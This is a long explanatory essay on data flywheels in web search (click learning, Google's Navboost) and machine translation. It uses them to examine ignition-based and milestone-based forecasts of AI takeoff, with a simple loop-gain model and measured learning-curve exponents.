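# Data flywheels in search, translation, speech and self-driving, and what they predict about AI takeoff

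## What a data flywheel is and how one could be used to forecast

A data flywheel is a loop in which using a product produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. The name comes from the heavy wheel in an engine, which is hard to start but then keeps turning on stored momentum. The usual examples are web search, machine translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars. A search engine can log which results people click, a translation service can keep the corrections its users type, a speech recogniser can keep recordings of what people say to it, and a car can store the moments when its driver took over. In each case, serving customers also gives the company examples of the task its software has to learn.

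Business writers care about the loop because a firm that starts it early might stay ahead permanently. The loop is also relevant to forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about takeoff, especially about its speed. If AI systems improve through their own use, the date when such a loop starts to matter might be more useful to a forecaster than the date when some system passes a test. The four older technologies have been around long enough to check that idea against real dates.

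### The links of the loop

The loop has five links: use, a recorded signal, training, a better product, and more use. *Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms*, a 2023 paper, describes one full turn of the loop in a small commercial product, a feature that converts a request in ordinary language into a database query. When a user types a request, the feature suggests a query, and the product's usage log records whether the user kept, changed or deleted it. If the user changed it, the log also records the final query. The developers pair that final query with the stored request and retrain the model on such pairs. They expect the retrained model to suggest better queries, which would bring more usage and therefore more pairs.

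If any one link fails, the loop fails. People can use a product heavily without the log capturing the data that matters. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of x.ai, a company whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, argued that Google's enormous store of mail and calendars didn't threaten x.ai, because none of it showed how a person replies to a software agent that is negotiating a time. The loop also stalls if the log fills up with cases the model already handles, according to *Data flywheel*, a glossary entry from Voxel51, which makes machine-vision tools.

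More training data can also stop improving the product. Hagiu and Wright point out that a smart thermostat quickly learns a household's preferred temperatures, and that more use adds little after that. What it learns about one household also doesn't make it better for new customers. The last link, from a better product to more customers, can fail too, so a company can have a huge log of usage data and no flywheel. A smart television can turn years of viewing habits into excellent recommendations, but people choose a television for its picture and size, so the better recommendations sell few extra sets.

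### Three sources of training data

Most products learn from several kinds of data at once, but only deployment data can drive a flywheel. Deployment data, such as the edited database queries, exist only because people use the product. Public data exist whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a translation system can learn from the proceedings that a parliament publishes in two languages. Commissioned data are produced by people a company pays, such as a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers.

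The difference matters because a product can improve and gain users for years without a flywheel, using only public data such as parliamentary records. More users do not lead parliaments to publish more. Commissioned data are a less clear case. Popularity brings revenue, which can buy data, but a rival with a rich investor can buy the same data without any users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the route from revenue to data in its model of AI progress as an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns more and the earnings pay for more chips and data.

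In practice, companies mix the kinds. The pipeline in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which is meant to make conversational models more engaging, takes in millions of logged exchanges with real users, along with feedback from paid data vendors, user researchers and content specialists who try each version through an internal interface. Both streams go through the same annotation process into the training sets. When the next version is better, nobody can tell which stream caused the improvement without training a version that leaves one out and comparing the two.

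### Ignition, milestones and two ways to forecast

Because of this problem of credit, we use a strict definition of when a flywheel starts. Ignition is the time from which deployment data drive a substantial, documented share of a product's improvement. Launching the product does not count, and neither does starting to save logs, since logs can sit unused for years. Good evidence would be a published comparison of the system with and without its usage data, or an engineer's sworn account of one. Companies publish such evidence late or never, so requiring documentation will tend to date ignition later than it really happened.

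A capability milestone is a stated level of performance, such as parity with people on a test or the automation of a job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a series of these milestones in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The last is artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each pair of successive milestones, the forecast starts with how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next unaided.

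Calling takeoff fast or slow requires defining where it starts and ends. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a report that measures it from a much earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to when it could readily automate 100%. Two people who agree on every date can still disagree about whether takeoff was fast because they chose different starting points.

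A forecaster can use these terms in either of two procedures. Both depend on a lag, the time between two dated events.

1. The milestone rule: choose a capability milestone, find the date on which a system reached it or extrapolate a trend to get that date, and add the lag that separated similar milestones from the outcome of interest in earlier cases.
2. The ignition rule: find the date on which a feedback loop began to drive improvement, and add the lag that separated ignition from the outcome in earlier cases. If there is evidence that the present loop is stronger or weaker than the earlier ones, shorten or lengthen the lag.

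Suppose, with invented numbers, that in three past technologies the outcome came four, five and six years after ignition, but one, six and fifteen years after the technology first matched people on a test. Ignition would then be the better date to forecast from, because its lags vary less. Forecasters would also need to recognise ignition when it happens, because a date that historians can fix only ten years later is useless for forecasting, however regular the lags are.

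Forecasters already combine the two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters used to base the date on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, but they concluded that nobody knows what length corresponds to the milestone. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI already speeds up the engineers who build it. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, the speed-up was 2x in August 2026, the excess over 1x was doubling every five months, and the milestone would be reached at 20x. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. In November, after the evaluator METR estimated that AI had sharply accelerated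 progress at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for a more demanding milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, to 2027.

These forecasts predict a milestone using evidence from the AI research loop, which is a different feedback loop from the data flywheel. In the research loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so the input is research work and users' data isn't needed. This loop even has something like an ignition test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

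### A simple model of loop strength

How much we can infer about later progress from an ignition date depends on how strongly one turn of the loop feeds the next. Two equations illustrate this, though nobody has fitted them to any company.

Let D be the amount of training data that a product has gathered and E its error rate. The first equation is a learning curve:

E = k·D^(−b)

Here b measures how steeply error falls as data accumulate, and k sets the overall level of error for a given design. The second equation describes how users respond:

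dD/dt = m·E^(−a)

The left side is the rate at which new data arrive, and m is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly lower error raises that rate. Halving the error multiplies the rate by 2^a, so if a is 2, data arrive four times as fast. If a is zero, users do not care about quality and data arrive at a steady rate.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dD/dt = m·k^(−a)·D^(ab)

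so everything turns on the product ab, the loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues use the same principle for much larger systems: the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

When ab is below 1, the data grow by a smaller percentage each year than the year before. The amount of new data may still rise every year, which can look like a flywheel picking up speed, but it rises by a smaller percentage than the total does. When ab equals 1, the data grow exponentially, and the error halves at regular intervals. When ab is above 1, the percentage growth rises over time, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real product does that, so the growth speeds up only until something outside the equation stops it.

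If b = 0.2, halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times as much data. Without feedback (a = 0), collecting that much data takes 32 times as long, so a product that starts with almost no data and has a 20% error rate after its first year reaches 10% in year 32 and 5% in year 1,024. With a = 2, the loop gain is 0.4 and each halving multiplies the elapsed time by 8, so the same product reaches 10% in year 8 and 5% in year 64. In general, as long as ab is below 1, each halving multiplies the elapsed time by 2^(1/b − a), and raising a by 1 cuts that multiplier in half.

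So a loop well below the threshold is still very useful, because reaching the same point in year 8 instead of year 32 could decide who wins a market. But its progress slows down, and anyone who expected the pace of the first years to continue would be badly wrong. Runaway growth requires a > 5. At a = 6, each halving takes half as long as the one before.

Halving the error takes 32 times as much data, so the loop runs away only if halving the error also makes data arrive more than 32 times as fast.

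### Measured learning curves

I used b = 0.2 above for convenience, and researchers have since measured real values. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments at the Chinese search company Baidu that used roughly 50 years of processor time. The researchers trained the best neural networks of the day on random portions of a data set, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size at each step. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in every field they tried. Putting their exponents into the formulas above gives these results:

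| Task and measure of error | b | Data needed to halve the error | Elapsed time to halve it if a = 2 | Runaway growth needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.2 | 32 times | 8 times | a above 5 |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times | about 2.5 times | a above 3.3 |
| Translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | about 225 times | about 56 times | a above 7.8 |
| Word prediction, cross-entropy | 0.066 | about 36,000 times | about 9,100 times | a above 15 |

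These figures date from 2017 and describe networks that the field has since replaced. The translation figure is also less certain, because Hestness and colleagues extrapolated it from a curve through the best model at each data size. When they held the model's size fixed, they found steeper exponents, 0.30 and 0.36, but also a minimum error that more data could not reduce. Still, the wide gap between speech and translation suggests that the same number of extra users could help far more in one field than in another.

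The exponent also depends on what counts as an error. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.309 when the model's first guess had to be right and 0.488 when it was enough for any of its first five guesses to be right. The loop gain, ab, stays the same as long as a and b use the same measure of error, because a measure that makes b larger makes a, the users' response per unit of that measure, proportionally smaller.

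Better designs moved the whole curve down but did not change its steepness. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words, for example, had nearly identical exponents. In the model, a better design therefore lowers k and leaves b the same. A lower k speeds up the loop, because better quality draws more data, but it cannot push a loop across the threshold. It can still make up for having less data. With the translation exponent, a design that cuts the error by a fifth helps as much as having nearly six times the data, so a newcomer with such a design can match a rival with that much more data.

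The curves also flatten at both ends. With very few examples, in what Hestness and colleagues named the small data region, a model does no better than guessing. A product in this region gets no help from its users' data, since the first few thousand examples make no noticeable difference. At the other end, they expected a region of irreducible error, where mislabelled examples and real ambiguity keep the error from falling further. Models also have to grow with their data to keep improving. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours.

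None of these experiments used logs from a live product. The portions of data were random samples, so each doubling added as much variety as the last. Real users repeat themselves, which probably makes b smaller, though a company that selects its product's failures for training might make b larger. The kind of data clearly matters, since *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of neural machine translation, found that the exponent can get much worse when a machine produced one side of each training pair (back-translation). *OWLS* (2025), which fitted curves for multilingual speech recognition and speech translation, identified failures that larger models did not overcome.

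### Why even a strong loop levels off

The equations put no limit on how fast data can arrive, but the number of users is limited. Suppose a product already serves a tenth of the people who could ever want it. If each person supplies a steady amount of data, the inflow can rise at most tenfold. With a = 5, the threshold for b = 0.2, the product reaches that limit when its error has fallen by 37%, which is less than one halving. From then on data arrive at a constant rate, as if a were zero, and the next halving needs 32 times the data.

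Hagiu and Wright stress that data also go stale. If a tenth of the stock loses its value every year, a constant inflow can never build up more than ten years' worth of data, so the error eventually stops falling. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) find a similar pattern in their formal model of the feedback, *A Model of the Data Economy*, where returns increase while a firm's data are scarce and diminish in the long run.

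The users' response may not be smooth either. Hagiu and Wright argue that where rare cases matter, learning from data may create little economic value until accuracy is close to 100%, after which small gains can be very valuable. Their example is driver-assistance systems, such as those that help prevent collisions and warn of lane departures. Improving their accuracy from 99% to 99.99% is extremely valuable because lives depend on it. In the model, a would be close to zero for years and then suddenly become large. A forecaster who measured the loop during those early years would wrongly conclude that it wasn't working.

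Similarly, a large stock of other data can make a loop's effect hard to see. Suppose a product starts with a billion public examples and its users add 50 million a year. In the first year its data grow by 5%, and at b = 0.2 its error falls by about 1%. The company can truthfully say that it learns from its users, but the loop has not reached ignition. The lag between launch and ignition therefore depends heavily on how much useful data the company could get without users.

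The ignition rule can still work when the loop gain is below 1, because it needs lags that repeat from case to case, and a slowing process can have regular lags. But a forecaster cannot infer from ignition alone that progress will accelerate. On the 2017 exponent, progress in speech recognition would accelerate only if each halving of the error brought in data more than ten times as fast, which few products could keep up for long. The number of users does not limit the AI research loop, although Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was still below its own threshold and getting stronger.

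## 1998–2016: search engines learn from clicks

Google launched in 1998 without a flywheel. It ranked pages using public data, namely the words on web pages and the links between them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google handled the words in the style of Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Google handled the links with PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed as students at Stanford. In *Why data matters* (2008), Hal Varian illustrated PageRank's principle with an example in which six links from sites such as the New York Times and the House of Representatives count for more than 20 from old college friends.

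PageRank learned from people, because a link is a human judgement. But people would have written those web pages even if nobody had used Google, so a new search engine could collect the same links as a popular one. Google's engineers still treat links separately from "user-side data", their term for records of how people interact with search, as Kim does in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

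Varian, who was Google's chief economist, described the history of search as a series of spurts, each of which began with a new kind of data and then slowed down. Digitised abstracts set off the first in the 1960s. Progress picked up again in 1992, when a US government institute released full-text documents along with human judgments of which ones answered which queries. The next new data were links between web pages, followed by logs of what people searched for and clicked. The logs were the first of these kinds of data that a search engine could get only by having users.

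### What a click means

A search log contains far more judgements than any company could buy, but people express them only through clicks, and the order of the results strongly affects what they click. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) draws on an eye-tracking study in which 36 students used Google to answer ten questions. The students usually looked at the top two results and were much more likely to click the first than any other. They read from the top down and usually stopped one result below the last one they clicked.

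Counting clicks therefore overrates whatever is already at the top, which is called position bias. An early Google signal, which compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked it, had this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people click whatever is in first place and 10% click whatever is in second. Two equally good currency converters in those positions would get very different scores, and a ranking based on those scores would keep the first one on top indefinitely. Nayak recalled that one of Google's engineers changed the signal to allow for position. One simple way is to divide each page's click rate by the usual rate for its position, which gives both converters a score of 1.

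Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, avoided the problem by treating clicks as comparisons. Suppose a search returns five results, A to E, and the user clicks only C, the third. The user has probably read and passed over A and B before reaching C, so the click is evidence that C is better than both for this query. It isn't evidence about D and E, which the user may never have seen. It also doesn't show that C is a good page, only that it looked better than the two above it. The bias towards high-ranked results can't explain the click, because C was ranked below A and B.

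A program can learn from such preferences by adjusting how it scores pages. Suppose the score adds up two things, how well the title matches the query and how well the body does, and that both start with a weight of 1:

| Result | Title match | Body match | Score, title weight 1 | Score, title weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

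To beat A, C needs a title weight more than 1.33 times the body weight, while 1.2 times is enough to beat B. Raising the title weight to 1.5 satisfies both preferences and puts C first. The new weights also apply to every other query, including ones nobody has typed before. With thousands of clicks, many preferences contradict each other, and the program looks for weights that violate them as little as possible.

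Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data*, tested learning from clicks on a meta-search engine, which combines the results of other search engines. After a couple of hundred training examples, it gave one group of users better results than Google did. A separate offline experiment used even less data. Kaitlin Cunningham (2017), who presented the paper in a Cambridge seminar, gave its training set as 112 queries, which the engine had sent to Google and MSNSearch over one month. These are tiny amounts of data, but the engine served people with similar interests and only had to reorder pages that two big companies had already found.

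Radlinski and Joachims then tested how well the method worked with bad data. They simulated users who judged each result from its short summary, made mistakes, lost patience and often gave up. In each round, 4,000 of these users searched and clicked, the program learned a new ranking, and the next round started from that ranking. This loop was a complete flywheel on a small scale, except that better results did not bring in more users. The rankings improved at all four levels of noise, even the highest, at which 48% of the preferences were wrong. They improved less as the noise grew, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

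People also reveal preferences across several searches. Someone who types "tap drips", finds nothing useful, tries "replace faucet washer" and then clicks has probably shown which page they wanted the first time. Radlinski and Joachims's *Query Chains* (2006) described how to learn from such sequences and tested the method on the Cornell library's search engine. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) used eye tracking and compared the inferred preferences with people's explicit judgments. It found that clicks were "informative but biased", and that the relative preferences inferred from them were reasonably accurate on average.

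### Navboost, a table of past clicks

Google's own system was cruder than this but had vastly more data. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an antitrust case over Google's dominance of search, which went to trial in September 2023. One witness was Eric Lehman, an engineer who had worked on search ranking at Google for 17 years. In the *Public Transcript of Bench Trial* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), Lehman explains that Google needed clicks because computers couldn't read a page to judge whether it answered a query, as a person easily can. Google instead showed pages to people and watched how they reacted.

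The main system for this is Navboost. Lehman called it "just a big table" in testimony quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025). For each query, the table lists documents and how many clicks each one received. When somebody types the same query, Google looks it up and raises the pages that earlier searchers chose. Navboost keeps separate counts for different places and types of device. The table covers the last 13 months of queries, and before 2017 it covered 18.

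Google uses Navboost in the second of three steps for ranking pages. It first uses its index, a list of the pages on which each word occurs, to find tens of thousands of matching pages. It then cuts these to several hundred using Navboost, PageRank and other signals, including measures of how well a page fits the topic and the user's location. Finally, slower machine-learning models reorder the remaining pages. Nayak repeatedly insisted in court that Navboost is only one signal among several, pointing out that many pages have no clicks at all.

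The clicks in the table vary in value. A long click, where the user stays away for a couple of minutes, is usually a better sign that the result was useful than a short click, where the user quickly returns to the search page. But Lehman called the correlation fairly weak. Someone looking for a phone number may find it and leave satisfied after five seconds, while someone else may watch a video for minutes without getting what they came for.

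Lehman classed Navboost as a memorisation system because it has data only on queries and pages that have already appeared together. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), he gives an example in which it has very little data. One person has clicked one result and two people have clicked another, but those two were in the United States and the current user is in Australia. Navboost then changes the scores only slightly. It changes them a lot for a query it has processed many times. When "COVID" was a new word, Navboost had no data on it, so Google had to rely on older methods that matched the text.

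Generalisation systems fill these gaps by looking for patterns across many queries. If people clicked a certain kind of page in 300 similar situations, the system predicts that they will in the 301st. Most of Google's effort on clicks in the 10 or 15 years before the trial went into these systems. One was RankBrain, a machine-learning system that learned from the logs. In testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), Nayak called RankBrain the biggest single launch for search quality he could remember.

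Some patterns take a surprising amount of data to learn. Lehman gave an example in Google's *Unified Click Prediction* (2023), a set of slides he was sharing with colleagues by June 2016. People who search for "dr" and a surname are sometimes looking for a vet, whose page may have "DVM" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in its title. Google ranked those pages too low. Its paid raters had judged about a million results in all, and one set of 15,000 ratings contained only a couple of relevant examples. The click data contained about a million such examples, as many as the raters' judgments on all subjects combined. Lehman put the total number of clicks at about 100 billion, or 100,000 for every rating.

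The difference between the two kinds of system helps explain why Joachims could beat Google with a couple of hundred training examples in 2002, while Google went on to collect billions of clicks. Adjusting a few dozen weights takes little data because every click provides information about every weight. A table needs separate clicks for each query, and no small search engine gets enough of them to fill one.

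### When the loop ignited

Accounts from people who worked at Google suggest that it began learning from clicks around 2005, if not before, though nobody outside the company can give an exact date. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer asks Nayak whether Navboost goes back to 2005, and Nayak answers that it is somewhere in that range and might be even older. In notes to Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a presentation from 2020, Lehman wrote that people had been working for more than 15 years on turning logged behaviour into judgements of quality, which puts the start in 2005 or earlier.

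Ignition, though, requires clicks to drive a substantial share of the improvement. The best evidence that they did is a forum comment by Kevin Lacker, an engineer who worked on search quality at Google from 2005 to 2009, partly on the Navboost team. In the comment, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Ex-Googler Forum Statements On Google Navboost*, Lacker wrote that by 2007 click data was "arguably the single most important component of the algorithm". The method worked without machine learning, as long as a few people had already searched for the same thing. In March 2008 Varian wrote publicly that search algorithms learned "to a large degree" from the logs of billions of past queries.

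So 2007 is the best single date for ignition at Google, nine years after launch. If Navboost mattered as soon as it started, the lag was about seven years, or less if it started before 2005. If only a public statement by Google counts as documentation, the lag was ten years. None of these people published a comparison of Google's results from those years with and without clicks. Lacker wrote from memory about a project he had worked on, and Varian wrote for a series meant to explain why Google kept people's data.

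Lehman wrote in the 2016 slides that ranking had relied more and more on clicks over the previous decade, despite worries inside the company. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) showed the court an internal Google document from March 2016 about Glue, an extension of Navboost that covers everything on the page besides the list of links. Glue's data already fed web ranking and the direct answers above the links, and it was a critical signal for Tetris, the system that fits the parts of the page together.

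A forecaster could have known at the time that the loop existed, because Varian's post was public in 2008. But Google later avoided confirming that it used clicks in ranking, and would say only that it used them to evaluate its systems. In a 2018 presentation, Lehman told colleagues not to discuss the subject except with people who needed to know. The reason, Lehman told the District Court, was that websites might fake clicks to push themselves up the results. Lehman added that pretty much everybody knew anyway. Even so, outsiders had little chance of finding out how much of the improvement came from the loop, which is a serious difficulty for the ignition rule.

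### Spelling and live experiments

Google also used its logs for work that had little to do with Navboost, learning from what people typed without having to interpret their clicks. According to Varian, Google built its spell checker by analyzing users' searches, not from a dictionary. Search logs can show that many people type one spelling and then immediately correct it to another, and they include names and new words that dictionaries leave out. Varian also said the logs gave Google better information about places, which improved local search.

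Clicks also helped Google decide which of its engineers' ideas to keep. In a live experiment, the company tries a change on some users and measures how they respond. In the version Nayak described, Google mixes results from the old and new rankings into one ordinary-looking page, and the clicks show which ranking supplied the better results. Each user sees results from both rankings, so differences between groups of users cannot distort the comparison.

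These experiments make ignition harder to identify. If an engineer thinks of a new formula and live traffic confirms that it works, the idea came from a person, but the company knows it is an improvement only because it has users. A search engine with few users has to run an experiment for longer to get a clear result. Lehman considered the paid raters a stronger guide to quality than live experiments, and the two sometimes disagreed, so Google never relied entirely on its traffic to judge a new formula.

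### Designing pages to learn from people

Lehman's internal presentations give the fullest account of how Google's engineers understood the loop. In *Ranking*, presented at a meeting for the whole search organisation in December 2016, he told colleagues: "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Beyond some basic processing, Google hardly looked at documents and instead judged a page good if people reacted well to it. Each searcher benefited from earlier searchers' reactions and left reactions that would help later ones, which Lehman compared to a proof by induction. The method failed and Google looked stupid when a page was new, had recently changed or had rarely appeared in the results.

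The designers of the results page therefore had to make it serve the user and also let Google learn something, or the next user would get worse results. Lehman made that argument at length in *Google is magical*, in October 2017. The title referred to Google's knack for finding things that seemed impossible to find, which Lehman traced to a two-way dialogue with users. With every query, Google gave out some knowledge and got a little back, and after a few hundred billion of these exchanges it began to seem clever.

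Lehman's model of good design was the old page of ten blue links. Its titles and summaries gave users enough information to choose the best result, and Google learned their choice from the click. Lehman believed that this bland design, which people had mocked for years, had made Google's results great. Google sometimes learned less from the boxes of facts beside the results. From an extra tap on one box, it could learn that the user wanted an overview and some further details. On another, users couldn't tell what a tap would reveal, so Google learned almost nothing from it.

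Both talks were meant to persuade. Lehman told the District Court that the 2017 talk was aimed at designers and senior managers, whose crowded pages were making clicks harder to interpret, and that the "magic" was there to inspire them. The 2020 version was partly meant to cheer up the logging team during the pandemic. Still, when the government's lawyer asked about the central claim, that Google learned most effectively through dialogue with users, Lehman confirmed having believed it in 2017. In 2016 Lehman had also predicted that learning from users would be the key to truly understanding language, but within about two years a model called BERT had learned much of that from plain text.

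The dialogue also leaves out one step of the flywheel. Lehman described how use produces data and how data improve the results, but not how better results bring in more users. A lawyer showed him a 2018 Google slide with three arrows circling the words "virtuous cycle". Lehman could follow the argument that clearer summaries lead to more meaningful clicks and so to better ranking. But better ranking doesn't produce clearer summaries, and Lehman told the court that he didn't understand why it was a cycle. The missing step doesn't affect the date of ignition, but these presentations don't establish whether the improvement then brought Google more searches.

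### Clicks that confirm themselves

A system that learns from clicks also influences which clicks it gets. Correcting for a result's position solves part of the problem, but people also click on things that are bad for them. In the 2016 slides, Lehman wrote that if Google simply showed people what they wanted to click, it would promote clickbait and porn and demote official pages. Google's strategy was to predict clicks anyway, because it could do that extremely well with trillions of examples, and then to fix the resulting problems.

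The worst case Lehman described in court was judging Navboost by clicks, the same data it learns from. The government's lawyer had read out a comment by another Google engineer, Alexander Grushetsky, from an email thread that began at the end of 2018. Grushetsky was fairly sure that Navboost alone raised clicks more than the rest of ranking combined, and thought it probably did more on other measures too. He added that engineers on other teams used to resent it for "stealing wins". Lehman agreed that Navboost was by far the best system at raising clicks, but called the fact misleading because the test was almost circular. Navboost promotes pages that got many clicks in the past, and people tend to click on the same pages again, so the promoted pages do well when clicks are the measure.

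Suppose a worthless page has a tempting title. People click on it, so Navboost ranks it higher, and more people see it and click. Judged by clicks, Navboost would appear to have improved the results, even though it had made them worse. More traffic would not expose the mistake, because each new click would count in the page's favor.

For that reason Google usually judged Navboost by a score from the paid raters, who worked for an outside vendor, rather than by clicks. The raters also helped engineers interpret the clicks. As Lehman explained in *Logging & Ranking*, engineers began with a small number of results they already knew to be good or bad, from ratings or users' direct feedback, and looked at how people behaved with each kind. They could then recognise the same behaviour in billions of other searches. Google's deployment data were therefore useful partly because the company had bought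 commissioned data to check them against. A rival with plenty of clicks and no raters would have struggled to notice a bad page that people kept clicking on.

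## 2001–2018: machine translation grows mostly without its users' data

Until at least 2018, machine translation improved mainly through public data and better methods, although translation companies tried several times to build a data flywheel. Web searchers usually click on a result, and Google learned from billions of those clicks, but people who use a translation service usually read the result and leave without giving feedback.

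### Learning from existing translations

In the early 2000s, most commercial systems translated with rules and vocabularies that linguists had written by hand. Statistical systems learn instead from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began running a yearly contest for translation systems in 2001, and Google entered in 2005 with models learned from parallel text (Och, 2005, *The machines do the translating*). In April 2006 Franz Och, who led Google's translation team, announced that the statistical system was open to the public (Och, 2006, *Statistical machine translation live*).

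Such a system matches sentences in the two languages and counts which words and phrases occur together. From this it builds a table of possible translations with a probability for each. It also counts how often word sequences appear in ordinary text in the target language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Spanish word "banco" becomes "bank" 70% of the time and "bench" 30% of the time. For a sentence about a man sitting down on a "banco", the system scores how well each word fits the English around it, and gives "bench" 0.4 and "bank" 0.1. Multiplying each word's probability by its score gives 0.12 for "bench" and 0.07 for "bank", so the system chooses "bench".

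None of this requires users, but it requires a lot of human translation. In the Los Angeles Times' *Franz Josef Och, Google’s translation uber-scientist, talks about Google Translate* (2010), Och said Google used standard research collections, United Nations documents in six official languages, translated web pages and, more recently, scanned books. Helft (2010) added the proceedings of the European Parliament, which human translators put into 23 languages. For small languages, Google could also draw on related ones, as its Yiddish system did with German, Hebrew and Polish. But in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), Och said Google could not build systems for languages with no translated text.

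### Mining parallel text from the web

The web contains far more translated text than the UN does, but nobody has labelled which page is a translation of which. Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues (2010), in *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation*, described how Google found the pairs among 2.5 billion web pages in six languages. Comparing every page with every other would have taken about three billion billion comparisons. Their method needed about 50 billion:

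1. Translate every page roughly into English with an existing system.
2. List every sequence of five consecutive words, and discard any sequence that occurs in more than 50 pages.
3. Treat two pages as a possible pair if they share one of the remaining sequences and were originally in different languages.
4. Score each possible pair by the two-word sequences they share, giving rare ones more weight, and keep a pair only if each page is the other's best match.
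5. Match up the sentences within each pair, and drop those whose words don't correspond.

The search and scoring took less than a day on 2,000 processors. The researchers then used BLEU to compare systems trained with and without the mined text. BLEU is an automatic score that is higher when a translation's word sequences more closely match those of a human translation.

| Language | Words in the starting collection | Words mined from the web | BLEU into English on 2009 news, before and after |
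|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 27.5 million | 272 million | 16.46 → 23.25 |
| Hungarian | 26.9 million | 199 million | 11.02 → 14.68 |
| German | 54 million | 3.8 billion | 20.03 → 23.35 |
| French | 480 million | 4.9 billion | 26.39 → 28.34 |
| Spanish | 441 million | 4.8 billion | 26.88 → 28.50 |

Mining could in principle create a loop without users, in which a better translator might find more pairs, which would train a better translator. An experiment by Uszkoreit and colleagues shows that this loop is weak. They built deliberately bad Czech systems, the worst trained on 1/32 of the usual data, and mined the web with each one. On one test, the worst system scored 9 BLEU points below the normal starting system, but the final system trained on the pairs it found scored only half a point below the one trained on the normal system's pairs. So only about 6% of an improvement in the miner carried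 over to the next system, and a second or third round would have added almost nothing.

### Why readers are poor judges

Most people use a translation service because they can't read the original, so they can't tell whether the translation is right. If the system drops a "not", the sentence may still read well. People who know both languages would notice, but they have less need of the service. A search user, by contrast, can open a page and see whether it answers the question.

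By June 2015, Google Translate was translating over 100 billion words a day, according to *Google Translate keeps getting better with your help* (Babst, 2015). The requests could show which phrases people wanted translated, but they did not contain correct translations, so they provided few useful signals.

### Attempts to collect corrections

One answer was to ask users for corrections. In 2007 Google added a link labelled "Suggest a better translation" and promised to use the suggestions in future updates, according to Softpedia's *Google Confirms We Really Need Translators*. In 2009 it launched Translator Toolkit, an editor for people who translate whole documents. The usual method there is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. The corrected draft is a much better signal than a click, because someone who reads both languages has produced a complete, correct version.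 Galvez and Bhansali (2009), in *Translating the world's information with Google Translator Toolkit*, wrote that Google's system learned from these corrections, "creating a virtuous cycle". Helft reported that Google added users' texts to its database for the more obscure languages.

But far fewer people translate documents than read them, and improvement did not bring more translators to the Toolkit. Google closed it in December 2019 because usage was declining, which it attributed to the many good tools available by then, including Google Translate.

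Microsoft built a similar system, described in Wendt (2010), *Better translations with user collaboration*, that let support staff correct machine-translated help articles. Microsoft reused a correction immediately wherever the same sentence appeared, much as Navboost reuses clicks for a repeated query, and later included it in retraining. Wendt called such edits just one way of growing the data, alongside manuals, dictionaries, government documents and web pages. Microsoft could also add existing professional translations in bulk. When it added its own material and that of TAUS, an association for sharing translation data, to its general system, BLEU on Chinese text from the software company Sybase rose from 34.81 to 44.49.

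Google's largest effort was Translate Community, a site where volunteers could translate phrases and rate existing translations. It opened in July 2014, when Google Translate supported 80 languages (Google, *Translate Community*, 2014). The volunteers supplied translations that the system lacked. Babst said it had generally been better with government and business documents than with casual conversation, as one would expect of a system trained on official translations. Google explained in its guide for volunteers that the system worked by analysing existing translations on the web, but sometimes lacked good ones for relatively simple words and phrases.

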